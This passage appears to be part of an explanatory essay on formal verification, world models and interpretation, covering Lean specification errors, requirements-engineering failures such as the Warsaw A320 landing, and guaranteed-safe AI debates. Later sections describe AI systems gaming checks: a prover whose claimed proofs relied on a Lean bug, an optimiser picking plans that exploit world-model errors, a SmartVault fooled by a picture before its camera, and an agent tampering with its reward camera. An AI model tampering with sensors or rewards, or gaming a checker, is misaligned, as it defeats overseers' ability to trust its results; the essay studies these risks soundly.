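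The researchers tried FEST on 21 examples: the Echo Machine, five variants of Paxos (a protocol by which computers agree on a value), two protocols for electing a leader, and 13 problems about linked lists. It found an infinite counter-model for all 21, taking between 0.06 seconds and a little over two minutes. On every example, three leading solvers, Z3, cvc5 and Vampire, either returned "unknown" or ran out of time after ten minutes. The researchers picked examples where they expected the problem, so these results don't measure how often it occurs. For 12 of the list problems, they deleted induction axioms that earlier researchers had added by hand. But the results do show that unintended structures make extra work for engineers by leaving them without proofs.

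There are other remedies. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) describes a case from its authors' own work in which an invariant was correct for finite structures but not in general. They generated finite models of increasing size, which gave them a hint of the infinite model and helped them correct the error. *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) rewrites a protocol in EPR, a restricted part of first-order logic where every formula that has a model has a finite one. A tool checks each step, but a person must guide the rewriting, and some formulas cannot easily be rewritten this way.

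An unintended structure can even help to prove safety. In *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification*, Lisitsa (2010) encodes a system as a theory in which a certain sentence is provable if the system can reach a bad state. If some structure satisfies the theory and makes that sentence false, by soundness the sentence has no proof, so the system cannot reach a bad state.

One example in his slides, *Finite Countermodel Finding for Infinite State and Parametrized Verification*, is the series of words b, a, ab, aba, abaab and so on, in which each new word is the last one followed by the one before it. No word in the series contains bb, and we can prove this with a structure of only five objects. Four are the possible pairs of first and last letters, and the fifth, "bad", stands for any word containing bb. Joining two objects gives "bad" if either is bad, or if the first ends in b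 and the second begins with b. The series then runs (b, b), (a, a), (a, b), (a, a), (a, b) and so on. It never reaches "bad", so the structure is enough to prove the claim for every word in the infinite series, even though its objects are not words.

### Model checking

Theorem proving starts from axioms, which structures other than the intended one can also satisfy. Model checking, the subject of Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis's lecture *Model Checking* (2009), starts from a structure instead. Engineers describe the system as a finite graph of states, listing the basic facts that hold in each, and an algorithm determines whether a given formula is true in that graph. For the vault, the states might record whether each door is open and where the diamond is, and the formula might require the diamond to be inside at every state on every path.

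Emerson recalls that model checking at first met with confusion. Logicians were mostly studying satisfiability, or whether any structure makes a formula true, whereas model checking concerns "truth under one given interpretation". A nonstandard step k cannot appear, because the algorithm examines only the given graph. When the formula is false, most model checkers produce a path through the graph that violates it. If that path is impossible in the real building, the graph describes the building incorrectly.

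The drawback is that the graph can be very large. A system of n components with m states each can have mⁿ states, so ten doors with four states each can have more than a million. Engineers have ways to shrink the graph, but they often turn to deduction for a protocol that must work for any number of computers. In *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, Pnueli reports a feeling in the field that really large systems need both approaches.

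The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues define is closer to model checking, because it evaluates a specification on a single world model m. The rival models given by the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem matter only if someone describes m by first-order axioms and reasons from the axioms alone. Permuted interpretations are possible either way, since we can reassign which objects in the building the states describe without changing the graph.

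### Can a permuted interpretation cause an accident?

A permuted interpretation cannot cause an accident. Suppose a guard's software uses the symbols from the earlier example of a shelf with a diamond, an egg and a camera, where d names the egg and s names the diamond on the permuted interpretation. The rules of proof depend only on the shapes of the symbols, so every derivation is the same on both interpretations. The camera frames depend on the light that reaches the lens, the software's output depends on the frames, and the motor that closes the door depends on the current it receives. No component takes the reference of d as an input, so the physical history of the vault, including any robbery, is the same on both interpretations.

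It would be different if a technician plugged in the wrong cable, so that the frames labelled "diamond" came from a camera pointed at the egg. That mistake could well lead to a robbery, but it would be a change in the wiring, which someone could discover by covering the egg and watching the screen.

Defenders of the logical diagnosis can accept all of this, because Quine and Putnam never offered indeterminacy as a cause of anything. Their claim is that there is no fact about what the symbols refer to, and so no fact about whether the vault behaves as the engineers specified. On this view, the soundness argument assumes what it needs to show, which is that there is an intended structure at all.

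This account of indeterminacy is fair, but the inference from reference to behaviour is weaker than it looks. At every moment, On(d, s) has the same truth value under all 24 interpretations of the shelf, so whether the system met that specification doesn't depend on which one we choose. The interpretations differ only in which objects make On(d, s) true. The same holds for a proved guarantee even if we admit many more interpretations, namely all those that make T true. If the engineers have proved "safe" from T, then "safe" is true under every one of them.

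The remaining question is whether T is true. Putnam's construction can supply an interpretation on which T is true of the world even though, in plain English, the diamond is gone. But the owner means diamonds by "diamond", so when she sees the empty shelf she will conclude that T is false. If Putnam's interpretation were as good as any other, practically any consistent description of the vault would be correct, and nobody could ever discover a mistake in one. A sceptic can reply that her word is as indeterminate as the engineers' symbol, but then so are the words in her insurance policy and in the police report. That would be a problem for every kind of assurance, not a special reason to distrust formal proofs. The soundness argument shows that if someone has an intended interpretation, and T is true on it, the existence of other interpretations does not make the guarantee fail. It does not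 establish that anything fixes what she means.

### When the specification is a goal

*Theorem Proving for Verification* (Harrison, 2008) describes formal verification as a chain from the actual system to a design model, then to a formal specification, and finally to the actual requirements. A proof covers only the middle link, between the design model and the formal specification. The first link is the condition that the world satisfies T. If the vault's walls are thinner than T represents them, the proof does not apply to the actual vault.

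The argument also assumes that the engineers try to prove the specification as a theorem. Suppose they instead give their sentences to a program that searches for a structure satisfying them, and plan to build whatever room it describes. One of the sentences is "something films every stone". This is true in a room that has a camera and no stones, so the program may return that room unless another sentence rules it out. An unintended structure can only block a proof, because a proof has to cover every structure that satisfies T, but a search needs only one structure and may find an unintended one. Training a learned predicate is also a kind of search, and the predicate's meaning is part of what training selects.

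A system that searches for proofs can go wrong similarly if its reward depends on getting past a checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean, a widely used program for writing and checking formal proofs, that allowed one command to report success without producing a properly verified proof. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The soundness argument doesn't apply to them because they were not real proofs.

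### Correct proofs of the wrong sentence

A formal sentence can also fail to express what the people who wrote it wanted, even when everyone agrees how to interpret its symbols. This is a fault in the last link of Harrison's chain, and a correct proof doesn't fix it.

Lean provides simple examples. Its functions must return a value for every input of the right type, so subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. In Lean, 3 − 5 is 0, and so is any number divided by 0. Wayne, a writer on software, points out that these conventions are consistent. Many theorem provers share the one about division. The conventions are also convenient, since rules such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c hold even when c is 0. One alternative is a logic with a third truth value for undefined statements, but Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*,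 objects that this would give up classical logic for little benefit.

Suppose a vault door must never stay open for more than 3 minutes, and an engineer expresses this as 3 − t ≥ 0, where the natural number t is how many minutes the door has been open. After 5 minutes, natural-number subtraction gives 3 − 5 = 0, which satisfies the requirement. The requirement is provable for every t, so the door can stay open all night without violating it. Similarly, a limit on breaches divided by patrols is easy to meet if there are no patrols.

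The engineer has misread the minus sign, which is a failure of interpretation in the everyday sense. But how Lean defines subtraction is a matter of fact, and the engineer could discover the mistake by computing 3 − 5 in Lean. The mistake therefore doesn't support the claim that the symbol has no determinate meaning.

Such mistakes are common in the collections of formal problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five such collections, with 10,318 problems in all. They got 4,833 warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction of natural numbers. Many warnings are false alarms, and the versions overlap, so these figures are not an error rate. But in 398 cases the checks produced a certificate of a definite fault, such as a counterexample. One example in the paper has hypotheses that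 contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them.

Errors can also make a problem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems that were unprovable as written. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, one of the same five collections, some of them caused by errors as small as a missing bracket.

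AI provers have exposed such errors in research mathematics too. Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic, found a trivial proof of problem 480 on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of problems. The mathematician John Baez reports that the proof relied on an error in the formal statement. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the statement had m ≠ 0 where it needed n ≠ 0.

Problem 124, which Aristotle proved in November 2025, is a less clear case. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call its formal statement weaker than what Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the collection that contained the statement, the statement included an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it. Thomas Bloom, who compiles the Erdős problems website, gave the fullest account in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion thread that Anh Nguyễn opened in November 2025. Erdős had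 asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had correctly proved the easier one. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder one both times and written it down wrongly. If so, the error was already in the English, and a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved it.

The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection have corrected 291 faulty statements. They have people review each statement, and they include simple test statements that should be provable if the definitions are right. They also regularly set AI systems to prove and disprove what is in the collection. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran their own prover on 236 of the collection's open problems. The prover settled eight and found short disproofs of several faulty statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis. Writing the statement before anyone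 has a proof also helps, because nobody can then adjust it to suit the proof. When OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, it used the statement already in the collection.

A safety specification is harder to check in this way. Mathematicians are suspicious of a three-line proof of a famous conjecture, but an engineer proving that a door never stays open too long may take an easy proof as good news. One test is to try to prove the same sentence about an obviously unsafe guard, such as one that props the door open. The requirement 3 − t ≥ 0 could also be proved for that guard, so it is too weak.

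## How do verified systems fail when the model of the world is wrong?

A specification can express exactly what its authors want and still not protect them, because the proof that a system meets it may start from a false description of the world. Requirements engineers, who study what software should achieve where it is used, have collected such failures for decades. Most of their cases involve aircraft, power stations and computer networks, not AI, but they are the main evidence for the engineering diagnosis.

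### World, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out an influential way of describing these failures in the 1990s. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises their definitions, which separate three kinds of statement:

- **W**, the world assumptions, describes how the environment behaves regardless of what the machine does.
- **S**, the specification, lays down what the machine must do, in terms of signals that it shares with the environment.
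- **R**, the requirement, states what the customer wants to be true in the environment.

The design is sound if W, S ⊢ R, meaning that R follows from W and S by logic alone. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Dalrymple and colleagues' world model corresponds to W. Their "safety specification" corresponds to R rather than S, because it concerns effects on the environment, while S describes how the AI system itself behaves.

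Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the example of a lift that the customer wants to stop level with the floor. The computer has no access to the car's position and can only switch the motor and read a sensor in the shaft. The design therefore relies on two facts about the environment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the specification S requires the computer to cut the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, we can prove from these facts that the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

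Suppose the brake wears until the car needs 12 inches to stop. The car now stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip as they step out. The program still satisfies S and the proof is valid, but W has become false.

W must also describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. Jackson warns that some of the changes that follow are very hard to predict, notably those in traffic patterns and in people's habits and skills.

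The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra hoped that a formal specification could separate software from the world around it, so that programmers would only have to satisfy the specification. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson replies that software and the world are inseparable. The developers of a radiotherapy system, for example, have to think about how staff position and restrain the patients. Zave goes further and says that for requirements the environment is "the only thing".

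### Tying terms to the world

W, S and R are formulas, so they are as open to reinterpretation as any others. Jackson's remedy is the designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what it stands for. One of his examples is:

Mother(x, y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y

Jackson settles on "genetic mother" after rejecting two other wordings. "The mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers count, and "the natural mother of y" leaves it unclear whether surrogates do. Even "genetic mother" might fail if engineers one day combine the genes of several women in one child. Jackson accepts this because a rule only has to be good enough for the working life of the system. For example, "b is a bird" is good enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

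Some ordinary words are bad starting points for definitions. Airline staff talk about flights, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. Jackson would designate planes, take-offs and landings, which people can recognise reliably, and use them to define a "trip".

Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, says that a designation corresponds to an interpretation in classical logic, with the domain restricted to the part of the world that the system is meant to improve. On this account, people describe the intended structure in ordinary language alongside the axioms, rather than expecting the axioms to single it out. Designations settle the questions on which builders actually disagree, such as whether a stepmother counts as a mother, even if a follower of Quine will object that the ordinary language needs interpreting too.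 The 2025 survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* still cites Zave and Jackson for the advice to avoid vague terms.

Jackson also says that when designations are missing, readers guess what a term means and test the guess against the sentences they have read. If a sentence seems false, they adjust the meaning until it comes out true, so they rarely challenge the sentence itself. This is much like Putnam's construction, which picks an interpretation to make a theory true, except that engineers do it by accident. Jackson treats it as a bad habit with a known cure and draws no conclusion from it about language in general.

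His warehouse example separates a wrong assumption from a wrong definition. We can define the expected stock of widgets as recorded deliveries minus recorded withdrawals, and designate the actual stock as the number of widgets in the building, which anyone can count. Claiming that the two figures always agree assumes that nobody steals widgets. If that is false, W is wrong. But suppose the owner cares about the actual stock and an engineer writes a requirement about the expected stock. No assumption has to be false for the system to meet that requirement while thieves empty the warehouse, because the definition is wrong for the owner's purpose.

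The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant comes closer than either to a failure of interpretation. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. According to Jackson, the indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve, and this contributed to the accident. He blames the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut". The indicator was correct about the electromagnet, so one could say that the builders had given "shut" an unintended interpretation.

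But the permutation argument concerns a different kind of interpretation, one that agrees with the intended reading in every situation. These two readings differed as soon as the valve stuck, and an engineer could have found the fault by tracing the wire. We could equally describe the fault as a false assumption that the valve is shut whenever the current is off. Either way, the repair is to put a sensor on the valve itself.

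### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An A320 has three main ways to slow down on the ground: spoilers on the wings that destroy lift, thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Reverse thrust in the air would be catastrophic, so the aircraft's logic blocked it until the landing gear indicated that the plane was on the ground. The reversers required compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs, with a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers required either that or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs. The pilots could not override these conditions.

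The crew expected windshear and flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, so the right main landing gear touched down first.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right leg touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
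| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left leg touches down and the logic releases spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |
| 34 | 2,890 m | – | Impact |

The aircraft used 755 metres of runway in the first nine seconds. The wheel brakes, which depended on wheel speed, took about four more seconds to start working, and the tyres were sliding on a film of water.

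O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a textbook extract, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the braking software, which had operated according to its specification. The extract doesn't report that anyone had formally verified the software, but a proof that it met that specification would have been correct, and the aircraft would still have left the runway.

Van Lamsweerde suggests that the designers may have falsely assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, but a tyre can slide on a flooded runway without turning. This is clearly a false W, but it covers only part of the accident, because the reversers depended on the shock absorbers, not the wheels. The corresponding assumption for the reversers would be that a plane on the runway always has enough weight on both legs, which was false when the plane landed fast on one leg.

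One could also call the failure a wrong definition. The plane's right wheels were on the runway and its left wheels were barely touching, so it was unclear whether the plane was "on the ground". Jackson would call this a hard case for the recognition rule. If "on the ground" means that both legs carry at least 6,300 kg, the logic classified the plane correctly for all nine seconds, and the mistake was to make braking depend on this condition.

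In both accounts, the problem is one that an engineer can state plainly and correct, not a rival interpretation that would have passed every test. The braking logic was also only one of several causes. The crew had accepted a strong tailwind and did not abandon the landing when they touched down late, and different definitions would not have changed those decisions.

In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin lists 30 variables from the description of the braking system in the pilots' manual. Eight of them are the computer's internal stand-ins for outside conditions, such as whether the main landing gear has touched down. As a precaution, he recommends giving each stand-in a separate name, so that "touchdown" refers to the event and "sensed touchdown" to the computer's record of it. The engineers must then write down any assumption that the two agree, so someone can ask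 when it might be false.

### Correct relative to a model

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made the general argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He begins with an incident in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system.

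Smith argues that a program works with a model of its surroundings, and that its specification uses the terms of the same model. A proof of correctness shows that the program and the specification agree, but not that the model fits the world. Every model leaves things out, which is what makes it useful, but actions take place in the whole world, including the parts the model omits. Smith adds that logicians have a good theory of how formal languages relate to models but no theory of how models relate to the world.

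This last remark brings him closer to the logical diagnosis than most engineers. But his example is of a model that left something out. The meaning of "missile" was clear enough for the officers in Greenland to work out that there weren't any. His argument shows that a proof is never enough by itself, but it does not show that W must be unreliable, since the lift company can measure the stopping distance every month.

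Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such faults in software that really did come with machine-checked proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they examined three systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, by reading the code and testing it. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. The proofs had taken this layer's good behaviour for granted, so these were wrong assumptions.
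- Three were in the specifications, which failed to state what users needed. These were wrong definitions in a broad sense.
- Two were in the verification tools, so that a reported proof might not be a proof at all.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, as soundness would lead us to expect. None of the 16 bugs came from an unintended structure either, but we can conclude little from that, because testing can only reveal misbehaviour. An infinite counter-model like the one for the Echo Machine stops engineers from completing a proof, so it causes trouble before a system is in use. Permuted interpretations never cause misbehaviour, so such a study could not detect them, however many there are. The study supports the view that false assumptions are a common practical obstacle, but it cannot refute Quine's claim that interpretation is indeterminate.

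### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, applies this lesson to AI in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He objects that combining a world model, a specification and a verifier only moves the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because somebody now has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

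Experience with spacecraft gives this some support. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool that could rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the code would not reduce the rest.

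Some of the dangers that worry AI researchers would be much harder to model than a landing. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed machines that make DNA only if it is proven safe. Critics reply that predicting the effects of a new virus would mean simulating a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

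Critics also ask how the owner of such a machine could know that it is the one the proof describes, since someone may have changed a circuit board or left a back door. This is a question of evidence rather than reference, and an inspector with enough access could answer it. But the inspection might have to be extremely thorough, and the maker might refuse to allow it.

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, accepts much of the criticism. Dougherty's post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes two gaps. In the spec–implementation gap, the computer does not do what it should. In the world–spec gap, "The computer wasn't wrong, your 'shoulds' were." A proof can close only the first gap. Dougherty therefore treats proof as one of several layers of defence, best suited to software such as the programs that secure network connections. By Dougherty's account,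 Omohundro would rather try to close the second gap as well. In *January-February 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dougherty tends to agree with Hatfield-Dodds that some advocates have promised too much.

Proponents reply that a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a written assumption may be as hard to check as the original question. Replacing one question with another helps when the new one is easier to check. In Jackson's lift, the question of whether passengers will trip becomes whether the car stops within 8 inches, which a technician can check with a tape measure. If the question is whether a chatbot will mislead people, a formal model of human psychology is probably harder to check than the chatbot.

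### Models that are vague but true

Ammann's main reply to the critics is that a world model must be sound but need not be exact. Every claim in it must be true, even if it leaves a great deal out. For example, a model might predict only that tomorrow's temperature will be below 50 degrees. This is a sound over-approximation, a description that allows for everything that can really happen and usually for more.

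Dalrymple and colleagues' definitions allow for this because their world model returns a set of probability distributions. Let p(s, a) be the true distribution over what happens next when the system takes action a in state s. The world model m is sound if p(s, a) belongs to the set m(s, a) for every s and a. The verifier computes the highest probability of a violation that m allows. If m is sound and this probability is at most 0.001, the true probability is also at most 0.001, because the true distributions are among those the verifier covered.

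Suppose a thief needs between 20 and 60 minutes to drill into a vault that holds a diamond, and the police arrive between 5 and 15 minutes after an alarm. We can prove that the police arrive first without knowing any probabilities within those ranges. If heavy traffic might delay the police for 25 minutes, a sound model must include that, and the proof fails even though the diamond would usually be safe. Allowing more possibilities makes a model more likely to be true but reduces what we can prove from it. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but we can't use it to prove that the diamond is safe. Sceptics doubt that anyone can build a model of a complex system that is sound and still narrow enough to be useful.

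Ammann thinks a suitable over-approximation exists more often than the critics suppose. She argues that one could show a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it is a far smaller task than modelling 36 trillion cells. However, it tests only for infection, so it does not address the critics' point that someone could use gene editing to insert a dangerous sequence into a cell. The over-approximation may be sound for infection, but someone still has to show that infection is the right thing to test for.

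Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in simulation. The engineers could not easily model the soft rubber on the bat, so they represented it with three extra springs. This model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann acknowledges, the simulation has no certified error bound. The robot's success is evidence that the model is usually close to the truth, but soundness requires that what actually happens always stay within what the model allows.

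She therefore expects the method to suit electricity grids, supply chains and other areas where the science is well understood, and does not recommend it for making chatbots safe.

Over-approximation would have helped at Warsaw if someone had thought to include in W the possibility that a plane rolls for several seconds before both shock absorbers compress. Nobody could then have proved that the reversers respond promptly after touchdown, and the failed proof would have exposed the weakness before any plane took off. But a world model can be uncertain only about the states it contains. If the designers of the radar in Greenland had allowed for every possible missile path, they would still have left out the moon. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* makes the related point that the approach requires us to "solve ontology", which roughly means finding the right categories for describing the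 world.

Engineers can find some of these omissions with obstacle analysis, a method van Lamsweerde describes. They suppose that an assumption is false and look for circumstances that would make it so. He applies the method to a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't intend to move. Finding this problem depends on someone knowing that air conditioning affects the engine, so the method reduces the number of surprises without showing that none remain.

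### How doubt about the model adds up

Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this doubt with the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the world model has been right so far, the chance that it stays right for one more step is at least 1 − ε. The chance that it is right for all n steps, so that the proof applies throughout, is therefore at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The steps need not be independent, provided that the one-step bound holds at every step.

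With ε = 0.001, the bound falls as follows.

| Steps | Lower bound on confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 365 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

If each step is a day, the owner of the diamond can be only 69 per cent confident that the proof will apply for a whole year. The difference between a verified probability of 0.999 and one of 0.9999 is negligible by comparison.

These are lower limits, and the true figures may be better because some errors in a world model are harmless, such as representing the vault's walls as thinner than they are. But a small ε is hard to justify. For 99.9 per cent confidence over a year of one-minute steps, ε would have to be about two in a billion. Establishing that from experience alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, would take about 3,000 years of operation without a single error. To be that confident in practice, we would also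 need to understand why the model is right, as we do with the strength of steel.

Errors also cluster. An assumption about wheels and runways may be right on nearly every landing in a dry year and wrong repeatedly in a storm. The bound needs a limit that holds at every step, so ε has to be large enough to cover the storm.

Ammann and her co-authors suggest verifying a system for a short period at a time, which raises the bound for each period. But ten runs of 100 steps add up to 1,000 steps, and the confidence for all ten together is still 0.37 unless someone checks the world model between runs or monitoring catches its errors in time.

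### When something searches for the errors

Few of the systems in this record faced a capable optimiser, meaning a process that searches many options for the one that scores best. These cases show which mistakes people make and which are exposed by ordinary conditions, such as rain or a worn brake. They don't show how often a mistake would matter if a powerful AI system used the flawed model to choose its actions.

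Suppose such a system compares 10,000 plans for guarding the vault, and ten of them pass the verifier only because the world model overestimates a wall's strength. These ten are also the cheapest, because they omit patrols. A random choice would be one of the ten once in a thousand times, but a system that picks the cheapest plan will choose one of them every time, without any intention to deceive. An estimate of ε based on ordinary operation would then be far too low, because the search leads to situations where the model is wrong.

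Dougherty expects specifications for human values, and perhaps even for mechanical engineering, to fail under this sort of pressure. A sound over-approximation would not fail, because its guarantee covers every state and action, including those a search would find. But soundness is a very demanding standard, because an omission that would cause one accident in a century of ordinary use may be the first thing the optimiser finds.

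## What does tampering with observations show about interpretation?

A system that searches for the best-scoring plan can exploit its sensors as well as the gaps in its world model. If the score depends on what a camera shows, putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens may be easier than guarding the diamond. This looks more like a failure of interpretation than a worn brake does, because the system produces the right image when its owner wanted the diamond itself protected. Whether it supports the diagnosis of logical indeterminacy depends on exactly what the camera's images leave undetermined.

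### A reporter trained on human answers

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) devised the guarded diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge* to illustrate this problem. Their system, the SmartVault, uses a learned model called the predictor, which predicts the video the camera will record next from the video so far and a planned series of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video they like best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge only the result, and a convincing enough picture in front of the lens would fool them.

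To predict the video correctly in that case, the predictor must somehow take account of the picture. Christiano and colleagues want to use the predictor to find out what is happening, so they add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People supply the training answers, but only in cases simple enough for them to be sure.

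To see what the reporter might learn, suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with networks of variables linked by probabilities. The human network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's network has a variable for each point in space, which records what is there. At least two reporters would fit the training answers:

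- The **direct translator** works out the human variable from the predictor's variables. It finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** uses only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

In every training case, people can tell what happened, so their beliefs are true. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. (If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss because it copies those mistakes.) The reporters disagree only when a robber deceives the camera in a way that people could not detect, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

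Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would favour the direct translator. They tested each idea by trying to describe a coherent situation in which it would fail.

| Method | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and supplies the answers | The operator knows about tricks that observers miss | The reporter simulates someone who checks for every trick that people can think of, and misses tricks that rely on unknown physics |
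| AI assistants teach people more science before they answer | People can label harder cases | Training a predictor may be a cheaper way to discover things than science that people can follow |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A translator needs a few definitions, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor's network is large enough, the definitions become longer than the model of a person |
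| Penalise slow reporters | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | In a very large network, looking things up may take longer than simulating a person |
| Penalise reporters that wait for the predicted video | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | The predictor may establish that nobody will notice a theft before it establishes whether there is one |

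They found the penalty on slow reporters more promising than the methods above it in the table, since a suitable set of hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage. In general, though, they reject a method if it fails in even one conceivable case. This approach shows that the human answers do not determine which reporter training will produce, but it does not estimate how often training would produce the human simulator.

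The report also assumes that the questions have definite answers, and looks for a way to find those answers. Christiano and colleagues call facts such as whether the camera shows the real room "not philosophically fraught". They count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows this. A diamond balanced on the threshold would not count, and neither would a dispute about undetached diamond parts.

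### A reward and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a similar point in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, using an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. Two of them explain the idea in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera, receives it as a reward, and chooses actions to maximise its reward.

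The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well:

- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees.

A capable agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.7 and the paper shows 1, the agent receives a reward of 1. This refutes the first hypothesis and agrees with the second. No experiment could do the reverse, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. From then on, the agent's best plan is to make sure the camera sees a 1, whatever the state of the world.

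The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent initially finds both hypotheses plausible and can run the test without risking much reward. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that might avoid the result, such as agents that imitate people or plan only for the short term, but they have concerns about each.

In one respect, the agent has made no mistake, because its reward really is whatever number the camera sees, and the piece of paper helped it find this out. The designers wanted the number to stand for the state of the world, but the agent cannot learn this from the rewards alone. Even if it also read the designers' notes and learned exactly what they intended, it would still hold up the piece of paper as long as it pursued reward. Philosophers discuss a related choice between the near and far causes of a signal.

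### Two vaults with the same image

In 1900, the mathematician Alessandro Padoa described a method that we can use to say exactly what a camera leaves undetermined. To show that a theory does not define one term using the others, we find two structures that satisfy the theory, have the same domain, and interpret all the other terms the same way, but interpret that term differently. A definition would have to give the term the same interpretation in both structures, so there can't be one.

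Suppose the domain contains four things: a diamond, a screen with a picture of the diamond on it, and two pixels of the camera's image, one in the middle and one at the edge. Each has a name, and d names the diamond. In(x) means that x is in the vault, and Bright(x) means that x is bright. If the screen is in the vault, it stands in front of the lens. The theory has two axioms:

- The middle pixel is bright if and only if the diamond or the screen is in the vault.
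- The edge pixel is never bright.

Vault A contains the diamond but not the screen, and vault B contains the screen but not the diamond. Both satisfy the axioms, and in both the middle pixel is bright and the edge pixel is dark.

Suppose someone tries to define "the diamond is in the vault" using only Bright, the four names and the vocabulary of logic, for example as "the middle pixel is bright and the edge pixel is not". This sentence is true in both vaults. Any other sentence of this kind also has the same truth value in both, because everything it mentions is the same. But In(d) is true in A and false in B, so no such sentence is equivalent to it, and "diamond present" is not definable from the camera's output. A camera with millions of pixels would not help if the picture on the screen were good enough.

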